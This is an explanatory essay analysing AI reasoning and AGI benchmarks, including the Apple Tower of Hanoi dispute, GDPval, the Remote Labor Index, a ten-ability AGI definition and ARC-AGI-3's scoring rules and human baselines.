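The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, took the results as strong evidence that they won't lead to AGI. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he wrote that a bright seven-year-old can learn the Tower of Hanoi with practice, though he conceded that people also make mistakes with eight discs. The Guardian and The Wall Street Journal covered the findings.

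The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected objections from social media in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, including Tony Ginart's point that people don't solve the ten-disc puzzle by hand either. Shojaee and colleagues had no human baseline, so they couldn't show whether the models did worse than a person would at listing hundreds of moves without a mistake. Marcus answered the critics in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. In a blog post with the same title, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) took a milder view than either side and described the tests as a more thorough version of the trick questions that expose failings in language models.

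The best-known reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), was partly a joke, though some of its objections were sound. Lawsen credited Claude Opus with most of the writing. Sukhareva, in *On Illusion of Thinking*, observed that people were sharing Lawsen's paper as a complete refutation. Shin (2025) had presented it to a journal club as genuine research from Anthropic, and apologised after learning that it was satire.

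### River crossings with no solution

A boat with three seats cannot get six or more pairs across the river under these rules. Lawsen noticed that Shojaee and colleagues had tested such cases and counted them as failures. They dropped them from the revised paper, but replied that most models had already failed with three pairs, a solvable case.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable cases. Gemini had little trouble with three pairs, so the failure at three pairs was specific to the models Apple had tested. It also solved cases with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. The four-seat cases are easier than they sound because one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, so every actor always has their own agent nearby. The hardest case was five pairs with three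 seats, which has very few solutions. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and the river-crossing result provides little evidence about reasoning models in general.

Lawsen also objected that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which can be very hard to find, although the checking program accepted any valid one. The revised paper's prompt no longer asks for the shortest solution.

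### Running out of room

Critics also argued that the models had failed at the Tower of Hanoi because the answers were too long to write. Lawsen estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens, which gives these lengths:

| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed to list them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

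With a limit of 64,000 tokens, no model could list the moves for 13 discs or more, however well it understood the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues removed everything above 12 discs from the revised paper. But the models had already failed at eight or nine discs, and listing the moves for eight takes only about 4% of the limit. Lawsen had at first estimated that models would reach the limit at six or seven discs, because he mistakenly assumed that they rewrite the whole list at every step. After correcting this, he accepted that the models fail well before they reach the limit.

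He then suggested that the models were choosing to stop. In someone else's replication, a model had written "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Stopping like this doesn't show that a model can't solve the puzzle. But the models Apple tested also made wrong moves early on, and cutting an answer short doesn't explain those. With eight discs, the first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255.

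Another explanation is that each move carries the same small risk of error, as each minute of a task does in the half-life model of METR's time horizons, so longer solutions fail more often. Eight discs take about twice as many moves as seven, so the success rate for eight should be roughly the square of the rate for seven. Claude solved seven discs between 50% and 80% of the time, which predicts a rate of 25% to 64% for eight. It almost never solved eight, so a fixed risk per move cannot fully explain the drop.

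In one of the posts that Zvi collected, the author noticed that above about seven discs, Claude stopped working through the moves in its reasoning and instead stated the general method, then wrote out the answer directly. That would explain both the sudden drop and the shorter reasoning. The shorter reasoning would then be a bad choice of approach, which better training might fix, and not necessarily the "fundamental scaling limitation" that Shojaee and colleagues suspected.

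Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the length explanation more directly by asking Gemini for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. Every answer was short, but Gemini still failed consistently once the puzzle had about eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did even worse, often moving the same discs back and forth. The evidence is limited to one model and ten trials per size, but it is hard to blame output limits for the failures at eight discs.

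### Knowing the method and carrying it out

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs. Such a program can be very short:

```
function hanoi(n, from, to, spare)
  if n == 0 then return end
  hanoi(n - 1, from, spare, to)
  print(n, from, to)
  hanoi(n - 1, spare, to, from)
end
```

He reported very high accuracy for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, each using under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. In Apple's test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one of the models that had failed with about half as many discs.

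Shojaee and colleagues replied that this programming exercise is so common that models have probably seen the solution in training, so a correct program is weak evidence of reasoning. That is a fair point, but it also weakens their own test. If the models already knew the method, their failure to list 255 moves shows only that they couldn't carry it out reliably by hand, not that they couldn't work out how to solve the puzzle. Someone who can explain long division may still make a mistake in a 200-digit example.

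Apple's own results support this reading. When Shojaee and colleagues put the method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, the models failed at about the same puzzle size as before, so they were evidently not failing for lack of a method. The researchers reported the same result for checker jumping and concluded that the models struggle even to follow prescribed steps. But their method for that puzzle was to try every possible move and backtrack from dead ends, so the models still had to search for the solution themselves.

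Shojaee and colleagues also asked how a model that cannot reliably follow a sequence of steps could write complex code. Later results on DeepSWE and similar benchmarks show that models can do this, partly because coding agents can run their programs and correct their mistakes. The models in the puzzle tests could not run programs to check their work.

The tests support a narrower conclusion than either side's headline. In early 2025, leading reasoning models could not reliably carry out a few hundred simple steps in one go, even when given the method. The results don't establish that the models were incapable of reasoning, and Apple toned down its wording. The abstract on Apple's web page for *The Illusion of Thinking* ends with "crucial questions about their true reasoning capabilities", but the revised paper leaves out "crucial" and "true".

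### From 255 moves to a million

Shojaee and colleagues said their main aim was not to propose a new benchmark, but other researchers soon used the puzzles as one. Most of this work was about making long sequences of steps reliable.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system called MAKER that completed a Tower of Hanoi task of more than a million moves without a mistake. Each request to the model contains only what it needs for one move. The system repeats the request until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, and discards badly formatted answers because they are more likely to be wrong. If the model picks the right move with probability p and always makes the same mistake otherwise, the right move wins the vote with probability

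1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Without voting, a model that is right 99% of the time would almost certainly make a mistake within 500 moves. If a move needed a four-vote lead to be accepted, the wrong one would win only about once in 96 million moves, and the system would have about a 99% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves for 20 discs. Meyerson and colleagues found that fairly small models without extended reasoning were good enough. But people had divided the task into single moves beforehand, so although the result shows that software can make a model's execution reliable, it doesn't show that the model can organise such a task itself.

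Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found in *LEAD* that in checker jumping it often isn't, even when the prompt contains the best strategy. Both list Apple and the Swiss university EPFL as affiliations. OpenAI's o4-mini handled most steps almost perfectly but got a few wrong more than half the time, so extra votes only confirmed the mistake. The model usually made these mistakes by leaving out a piece when copying a long row of identical red pieces.

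Their solution is to have the model predict eight steps ahead whenever its answers disagree, starting from both the current position and the one before, and to combine the predictions. This helps because a step can be hard from one starting point and easy from another. GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right half the time when it started at that step, but every time when it started two steps earlier. On the puzzle with 13 pieces of each colour, which takes 195 moves, o4-mini succeeded in 76% of runs with this method and in none with voting alone. Discarding earlier steps can therefore remove information that would have prevented a mistake. How much a model may remember also became an issue with ARC-AGI-3.

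Researchers also used the puzzles to study other kinds of model. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained models with an external memory on small Tower of Hanoi puzzles and found only limited success on larger ones. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) trained small language models on all four puzzles. The best model solved 97% of the Blocks World validation puzzles, but only the one-disc version of the Tower of Hanoi. Results from such small models are weak evidence about frontier models, but the gap in performance between puzzles is another reason not to treat them as measures of a single reasoning ability.

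### Newer models on the same puzzles

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models without special harnesses on nine puzzles, including three of Apple's. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of all cases. Both GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro solved river crossings that the other models could not, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet again failed early. The stronger models still failed at higher difficulties, but not in a consistent order. For example, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, but GPT-5 Pro did not.

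Utsho and colleagues argue that real reasoning should get worse gradually and that a sudden collapse suggests pattern matching. But by their own formula, a small, steady error rate also produces a sharp drop when solutions get much longer. Their tests also call for some caution, because badly formatted answers count as failures and the paper's example of a solved water-jug puzzle stops one step short of the target.

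The dispute was still going in July 2026, when Quanta Magazine interviewed several of the people involved for *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called Apple's results "wrong" and blamed a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He said models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem, but gave no scores. Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, thinks Apple had found the limit of how many steps the models' training had prepared them to follow. In his view, newer models can follow more steps, probably without having learned the underlying methods in most cases.

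Marcus had asked why anyone would trust a model with molecular biology if it couldn't solve the Tower of Hanoi. The mathematics of 2026 undermines that inference, because it shows that a model can fail at long, repetitive work and a later one can still solve research problems that had defeated experts. But reliability still matters. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose laboratory had published results similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine that people want AI to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not they call it reasoning.

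## Three measures of AGI published in autumn 2025

Within about six weeks in autumn 2025, researchers published three measures much broader than Apple's puzzles, which tested one narrow skill. Two were based on paid work and one on human mental abilities. OpenAI's GPT-5 performed very differently on each. On GDPval, experts preferred its work to a professional's in 39% of comparisons. It completed 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index and scored 57% on the measure of mental abilities, where 100% means AGI.

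### GDPval: experts compare finished work

OpenAI built GDPval to test AI on the kind of work covered by OpenAI's definition of AGI. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. From these they chose 44 mostly digital occupations with high total wages, such as lawyers, nurses and sales managers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote for a client from a price list, following international standards that the model must look up. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average.

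For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled work by models and by a human professional, spending over an hour on each comparison. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional's work in 47.6% of comparisons. The graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model (Grok's work occasionally included its name), and agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

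Work that loses a comparison can still be useful. When more experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they rated 29% of its answers as bad or catastrophic and judged another 23% to be better than the professional's. Most of the rest were acceptable but weaker.

Someone still has to find out which answers are good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that a professional needs 404 minutes for an average task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt, which GPT-5 produces in about 4.5 minutes. If the professional does the task from scratch whenever GPT-5 fails to win, the expected time is

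4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

GPT-5 is 90 times as fast as the professional, but using it this way makes the work only 1.12 times as fast. Reviewing takes enough time that even a model that always won would make the work only about 3.6 times as fast.

OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, made the fairly modest claim that people in these jobs could hand some of their work to a model and do more valuable things instead, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. Patwardhan was encouraged by the pace of improvement, since GPT-4o, released about 15 months earlier, had scored only 13.7%. Futurism's *PhD-Level Liar*, however, described GDPval as an attempt to justify the financial viability of OpenAI's models.

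### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI built a benchmark from jobs that freelancers had already finished. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 of these projects, most of them from the freelancing site Upwork. One project was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of the earbuds' features, which took a freelancer 60 hours. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half took 11.5 hours or less.

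Three evaluators compared each AI agent's work with the freelancer's. The agent passed a project if most of them thought that its work met the client's brief as well as the freelancer's did and that a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent, Manus, passed six projects, or 2.5%. These were mostly cheap, worth $1,720 in total, compared with $143,991 for all the projects.

The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. The low scores are believable mainly because so many failures were obvious. About 18% of the agents' submissions had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete, including videos that lasted 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes.

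*Beyond the Hype*, a United Nations University blog post, concluded that AI agents fail at 97% of real remote work. That conclusion is too broad, because the projects tested cover only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues excluded back-end programming, which AI is relatively good at, because evaluators couldn't easily inspect it in a web browser. They also excluded tutoring and other work that involves dealing with the client, which would probably have been harder for the agents. It isn't clear whether a representative sample would have given a higher or lower score.

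### Why the two work tests disagree

Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* presented the two results as a disagreement between OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety about how much remote work AI can automate. It suggested that models benefit from GDPval's detailed instructions, while the Remote Labor Index uses the vaguer descriptions that real clients write.

Some evidence supports this. Patwardhan and colleagues cut their prompts to 42% of the original length, removing hints such as where to find data in the files, and GPT-5 did worse. But the Remote Labor Index isn't especially vague either. Its reviewers checked that each brief and its files contained enough information to complete the project. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a comparison for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) concluded that both benchmarks supply everything the model needs. Ordinary office workers have to ask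 questions, sort through irrelevant files and know their company's policies. The clean instructions are therefore a good reason to think both tests overstate how well AI would do in a normal job, but they explain less of the gap between the two.

Length doesn't explain much of it either. Remote Labor Index projects are longer than GDPval tasks, and models did worse on the GDPval tasks that took people more time. But when the Center for AI Safety later grouped the freelance projects by length, models did no worse on the long ones. They still couldn't do some jobs that a professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing music, but they could do hours of coding in minutes. This is also a problem for applying METR's time horizons to remote work in general, since the method assumes that tasks get harder for AI as they take people longer.

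The two tests define success slightly differently. GDPval's graders only chose the better work, so a model could win with work that no client would accept if the professional's was worse. The Remote Labor Index also required that a client would accept the model's work. Still, both tests compare the model's work with a professional's, and the stricter standard makes little difference for files that won't open.

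The biggest difference between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index is probably the type of work. According to Brand and Burnham, GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, usually delivered as an Office document. The Remote Labor Index needed projects that evaluators could look at or listen to, so it includes many video, design and 3D modelling projects. Agents did well on the few projects that suited them, including report writing, data visualisation and some audio editing. A model that is good with text and poor with video can therefore score well on GDPval and badly on the Remote Labor Index.

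Brand and Burnham also suspected that the tools had held the agents back. The first tests gave the agents an hour per project and little relevant software. The benchmark's developers replied that they had since extended the time limit and installed more programs, but that Claude Opus 4.5 had still scored only about 4%.

### Ten abilities and one total

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues published a list of tasks, with examples, that anyone can give to a model and mark by hand, rather than a fixed test. To test whether a model stores new memories, for instance, a person might ask it for a grocery list mentioned in an earlier conversation. To test whether it makes up facts, they might ask about Napoleon's South African campaign, which never happened.

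Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points. GPT-5 got 10 for reading and writing, 10 for mathematics, 9 for general knowledge, 7 for reasoning about new problems and 6 for hearing. It got 4 each for working memory, memory retrieval and vision, 3 for speed and 0 for storing new memories. Its total score was 57 out of 100, compared with 27 for GPT-4.

Hendrycks is also a senior author of the Remote Labor Index, so the same organisation was involved in both GPT-5's highest score and its lowest. The definition concerns mental abilities rather than paid work, so a score of 57% doesn't mean that GPT-5 could do 57% of anyone's job. An average graduate would score below 100%, since that requires mastery of everything on the list.

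The total also depends on how the abilities are combined. Using the same ten scores:

| Rule | GPT-5's total |
|---|---|
| Equal weights, as published | 57% |
| Triple weight for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics | 72% |
| Memory storage and retrieval count as one ability | 61% |
| Half the total weight on the three memory abilities | 48% |
| The weakest ability sets the total | 0% |

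In the second row, the three favoured abilities average 96.7% and together have 9/16 of the weight. The other seven average 40% and have 1/16 each.

The third row is a fairly natural alternative. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces an earlier list of 16 broad human abilities by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of Hendrycks's co-authors. On that list, storing and retrieving long-term memories is a single ability. The definition splits it in two, which gives more weight to GPT-5's worst area and lowers its score by four points. Aguilera Briones credits the definition with taking its structure from a theory that the definition's proponents can't simply revise, but objects that they still had to choose the weights, the rule for combining scores and how to adapt human tests to machines. The split suggests that they had some freedom over the structure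 too.

Hendrycks and colleagues admit that other weights would be reasonable. They also warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) argues that using the ordinary mean is a mistake, because it lets skill in mathematics make up for having no memory. It proposes combining the scores by many rules, from the ordinary mean to much stricter ones that penalize weak abilities, and averaging the results. GPT-5 scores 24% on this measure and GPT-4 scores 7%.

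The objection is sound, but the number is hard to interpret. One rule, the geometric mean, multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the total zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number. With the published scores, replacing GPT-5's zero with a millionth of full marks gives a geometric mean of about 15%, while replacing it with a thousandth gives 31%. Nobody has measured GPT-5's memory precisely enough to choose between these two values.

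The stricter rules can also exaggerate progress. A model identical to GPT-5 except for a 30% score on memory storage would have an ordinary average of 60%, up from GPT-5's 57%, but its geometric mean would be 54%, up from 0%. Fourati supports the 24% figure by noting that GPT-5 Pro scored a similar 18% on ARC-AGI-2, but the two percentages measure different things and there is no reason to expect them to match.

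GPT-5's zero for memory may also be less serious than it looks. Developers often work around the missing memory by including a long record of past work in the model's input. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they are expensive and break down over weeks of work. They suggest that a real memory system might keep adjusting the model's own parameters. The workarounds have since improved. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra can keep notes when its context window fills up in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and can search earlier parts of its work. A model with notes like these might well remember a grocery list. Whether it deserves points for memory depends on whether the notes count as part of the system, and Aguilera Briones lists the treatment of memory among the choices that the definition leaves open.

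### Later scores and a missing one

The definition's published scores stop at GPT-5. Researchers were still using its ten abilities in November 2026, but without newer scores there is no good way to tell how far the total has risen. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a model was unlikely to reach 100% within a year.

The top score on the Remote Labor Index has risen from 2.5% to about 16%. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 had completed 15.8% of the projects, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5.) The newsletter Import AI (2026) called the rise a significant improvement in AI's ability to automate freelance projects.

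Part of that rise came from a better harness. Agents now had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised their work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is better evidence of progress in the models, because both used this harness. Fable 5 had a larger budget, $150 per project compared with $50 for Opus 4.8, but its tokens cost more, so the extra money didn't necessarily buy more work.

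The Center also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge. It ranked the models in roughly the right order but passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, nearly three times as much as people did. One of GPT-5.5's submissions shows how an AI judge can go wrong. The client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and a realistic picture based on it. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface detail. Anyone who opened the 3D file would notice, but AI judges are still bad at using 3D software. Automatic scores may therefore be fine for comparing models, but they are a poor guide to how much work AI can do.

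GDPval scores rose faster than scores on the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, so the gap between the two tests grew. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro was winning 60% of GDPval comparisons and tying another 14%, according to Brand and Burnham. Scale Labs' RLI leaderboard lists the ordinary GPT-5.2 at 2.5%. Argus Report put GPT-5.4 at 83% on GDPval in March.

OpenAI didn't report a GDPval score when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September. EconoTimes (2026) pointed out the omission in a report on Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results and argued that the published results didn't establish whether Astra met OpenAI's own economic definition of AGI. OpenAI gave no reason in its announcement, but GDPval may have become expensive to run and no longer very informative. Brand and Burnham had already called it the closest to saturation of the benchmarks they compared, and noted that some tasks leave little room to improve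 on the professional's work. About 5% of the public tasks were also out of date, including one that requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period were still to come.

The omission is therefore weak evidence that Astra did badly. But even a very high score would have shown only that experts liked its work on self-contained tasks, whereas OpenAI's definition of AGI requires "highly autonomous systems". OpenAI did report results on AutomationBench, which it lists under professional work. Astra scored 41.4%, more than double the 18.1% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

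## ARC-AGI-3: how the scoring rule shaped the first reactions

Scores on different scales also caused confusion over ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's benchmark. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced it on 25 March with the words "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human figure meant that people had finished every game, while the AI figure measured how few moves a model needed compared with a very good player. The early argument was largely about how much of the gap came from the scoring.

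### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games, each played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Nothing happens until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

In an invented game of this kind, the first screen shows a white square, a yellow ring and a grey wall with a gap in it. The player presses a key and the square moves left. A few moves later the square touches the ring, which fills with colour, and the gap in the wall closes. The player has to work out whether that was progress or a mistake, and every move made to find out counts towards the score.

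*ARC-AGI-3*, the technical paper, lists four abilities the games should test: exploring, working out how the game behaves, working out the goal, and planning. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. AI models get a prompt that says little more than that they are playing a game and should try to win.

ARC Prize set up its own studio to design the games. Like the older puzzles, the games rely only on core knowledge, which includes the idea that some objects pursue goals. They avoid letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". Random moves should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, except in the opening levels, which serve as tutorials. In one public game, random play beats the first level once in 355 tries.

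Every game also had to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. ARC Prize considers two games too similar if one program can solve both and is at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. This test only catches near-copies. If each game takes 100 lines to solve and a joint program takes 120, the games pass, although their solutions could share 80 lines.

Of the games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private, for testing commercial models, and 55 are fully private, for the competition. ARC Prize had concluded that the public and private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 were too similar, so it made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 harder than the public ones and different from them.

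### From moves to a percentage

The score counts only moves that affect the game, so a model can think for as long as it likes. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the current rule for a completed level, where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the AI took:

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An unfinished level scores zero. A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1. This score can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the AI completed. The total score is the average over all games.

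Suppose that a game has five levels with a baseline of 10 actions each, and that an agent solves the first three in 10, 20 and 40 actions before getting stuck:

| Level | Weight | Actions | Efficiency (h / a) | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 40 | 25% | 6.25% |
| 4 | 4 | unfinished | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | unfinished | 0% | 0% |
| Weighted average | | | 18.3% | 11.25% |

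The agent completed 60% of the levels, which account for 40% of the total weight. It would score 18.3% if the rule used plain efficiency, but it scores 11.25% under the actual rule.

The technical paper gives two different maximum scores for a level. Its text gives 115%, but its equation limits h / a to 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow 132%. The documentation also gives 115%, as do the formulas in three papers about systems that play the games, *VISTA* (2026), *OPINE-World* (2026) and *Workspace Optimization* (2026). With a maximum of 115%, an AI gets the top score for a level by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

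To save money, ARC Prize stops an official run once the model has taken five times the baseline number of actions on a level. The lowest possible score for a completed level is therefore 4%, so ARC Prize's example of an AI that takes 100 actions instead of 10 and scores 1% can't occur in an official run. ARC Prize considers the effect on scores negligible, because levels completed that slowly add almost nothing to the score. But stopping a run also prevents the model from scoring on later levels. In the example game, an agent that needed 60 actions for level 1 and then matched the baseline on the other four would score about 94% without the limit and zero with it. There is no sign that the models of March 2026 played like that, but exploring slowly at first and then playing efficiently is a reasonable way to learn a game.

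ARC Prize counts actions to penalise blind trial and error, which the top two entries in a 2025 preview competition had used. It scores each level separately because the sixth level of one game takes about ten times as many actions as the first and would otherwise dominate the score. It gives later levels more weight because an AI may get through a tutorial by luck. It also caps the score for each level so that an AI can't inflate its average by finding a 2-action trick on a 20-action level.

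The reason for squaring is weaker. Without squaring, an AI that takes twice as many actions as a person would get 50% for the level, which ARC Prize thinks is too much for such inefficient play. That is a judgement about how harsh to be, since an unsquared score would also penalise trial and error, only less severely.

### Two scales in one headline

The scoring rule was stricter at launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players and that a level score couldn't exceed 100%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.37%, GPT-5.4 0.26%, Claude Opus 4.6 0.25% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0%. The Decoder warned that ARC Prize had measured people and machines on different scales, and critics on social media and forums made the same complaint at greater length.

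Critics first objected to the claim that humans score 100%. ARC Prize included a game only if at least two people had finished every level, and sent the other games back to their designers. The 100% was therefore a condition for including a game rather than a result of the testing, and it would have held even if eight out of ten people had failed every game.

The critics also thought that second-best was too high a standard for "human" performance. The standard was second out of about ten players, not second out of all the participants, as some critics believed. But ARC Prize picked the second-best player separately for each level, so to score 100% an AI had to match a composite of several people at their best. Suppose ten equally good players finish a six-level game and only chance decides their order on each level. The probability that a particular player comes first or second on all six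 levels is 0.2⁶, or about 1 in 16,000. Real players differ in skill, so the best would have a better chance, but very few people could have scored 100% under the rule that ARC Prize applied to AI.

The scores below 1% are also hard to interpret, because very different performances can produce the same score. If every game had six levels, a model could score 0.37% by completing the first level of every game, a sixth of all the levels, with 3.6 times the baseline number of actions. Another model could get the same score by matching the baseline on the first level of one game in 13 and completing no other levels.

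ARC-AGI-2 had a similar ambiguity. People had collectively solved all of its puzzles, but the average person scored 66%, according to ARC Prize in *AI's Achilles Heel*, a Scientific American interview about the benchmark.

Chollet's definition of AGI requires learning as efficiently as a human can, so whether solvability is the right standard depends on what "a human" means. If it means at least one human, a game that two people in ten can finish is a fair target, but if it means a typical human, many of the games are too hard. ARC Prize could defend the first reading, but then the matching figure for AI would be the share of games that at least two runs in ten could finish, rather than an efficiency score.

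### What the human players did

During the 2025 preview, people played the games online, and ARC Prize couldn't be sure they were playing for the first time. For the full benchmark, it brought members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. Participants had one attempt at each game and earned $115 to $140 for taking part, plus $5 for each game they finished. According to the technical paper, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, released with 342 recorded plays of the 25 public games, gives the number of participants as 458.

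The recordings support the critics' objection to the 100% figure. Players finished the game in 145 of the 342 plays, or 42%. All 10 players of r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35 and 2 of 12 finished sp80. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished. ARC Prize's statement that five or more people typically beat each game also holds, since 16 of the public games were each beaten by at least five people.

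Those figures understate how well people did, because they don't count partial success. In bp35, ten of the 14 players completed at least six of the nine levels, and four of them got stuck on the last one. Players did struggle with sp80, where seven of the 12 completed no more than two of the six levels. Across all the public games, players completed 1,614 levels, about 63% of the number they would have completed by finishing every game.

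Some players also gave up early. Half of the failed attempts lasted less than six minutes, although players had 20 minutes before anyone asked them to wrap up. Players earned $5 for each game they finished and had limited time, so it made sense to leave a hard game and try another. But ARC Prize excluded people who had rushed through the games with little effort, which probably raised the success rate. The 42% finishing rate is therefore only a rough guide to how many people could finish these games if they tried.

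*Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) puts people and AI on the same scale by ranking AI runs among the recorded human plays of each public game, first by levels completed and then by actions. One run that scored 43.9% ranked slightly above the middle of the human plays on average, and another that scored 38.1% ranked somewhat below it. This suggests that a typical first attempt by a person would score around 40%, though the conversion is imprecise because a run can do very well at some games and fail at others.

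A fairer headline would therefore have compared roughly 40% for a typical person with less than 1% for AI. Even this comparison may favor people, because AI's official scores come from the semi-private games, which are harder, while the released recordings of human play cover only the public games.

The critics were right about the headline, but the scoring explains only part of the gap. If a completed level is worth at least 4%, a model with a total of 0.5% completed at most 12.5% of the levels by weight. In the average public game, 45% of players completed all of them. That figure might be considerably lower for harder games, but the models were evidently failing most levels outright, and no reasonable way of scoring them would have brought them close to people.

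Critics also complained that nobody had told the models to use as few moves as possible. That objection is weaker, because ARC Prize says it gave people the same information. A person who wandered around a level out of curiosity also lost efficiency. A separate dispute arose over whether models should also have had tools and a harness.

### The April change

ARC Prize changed the scoring rule on 14 April, less than three weeks after the launch. It replaced the second-best player with the median player and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. ARC Prize had by then received nearly a million scorecards for the public games. It gave two reasons for the change.

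The baseline could depend on luck. On at least one level, an early choice could rule out the shortest solution before the player had any way of knowing it would. A player who guessed correctly could then set a baseline that equally good players who guessed wrong couldn't reach.

The other reason was that one weak level could spoil an excellent game. Suppose that someone plays the first five levels of a six-level game in far fewer actions than the baseline, but takes 25 actions instead of 20 on the last. With a maximum of 100% per level, the score is

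(15 × 1 + 6 × 0.64) / 21 ≈ 90%

With a maximum of 115%, the surplus from the first five levels makes up for the sixth, and the player gets 100%.

Both changes address real faults, but the "median player" baseline is less lenient than it sounds. ARC Prize takes the median only of the people who completed the level, and uses the slower of the middle two when the number is even. With four or five finishers, the baseline is the third-best player. With two or three, it is still the second-best, as it was under the old rule. Only two or three people completed the final level, which has the most weight, in five of the 25 public games. In bp35, two of the 14 players completed it, so the baseline is the slower of those two, while the median of all 14 would be someone who never finished. Leaving out failed human attempts makes AI look worse in comparison, as it does with METR's time horizons.

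ARC Prize estimated that the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI. A small rise would be expected for the models, which had all scored below 1%, but half a point seems too small for people. If the new baseline player takes 20% more actions than the old one, every level score below the maximum rises by 44%, which would raise a person's score from 30% to 43%. ARC Prize did not publish the calculation behind its estimate.

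The April version of the technical paper lists Opus 4.6 at 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.4%, GPT-5.4 at 0.2% and Grok 4.20 at 0.1%. Opus had been third at launch, so the launch ranking evidently meant very little.

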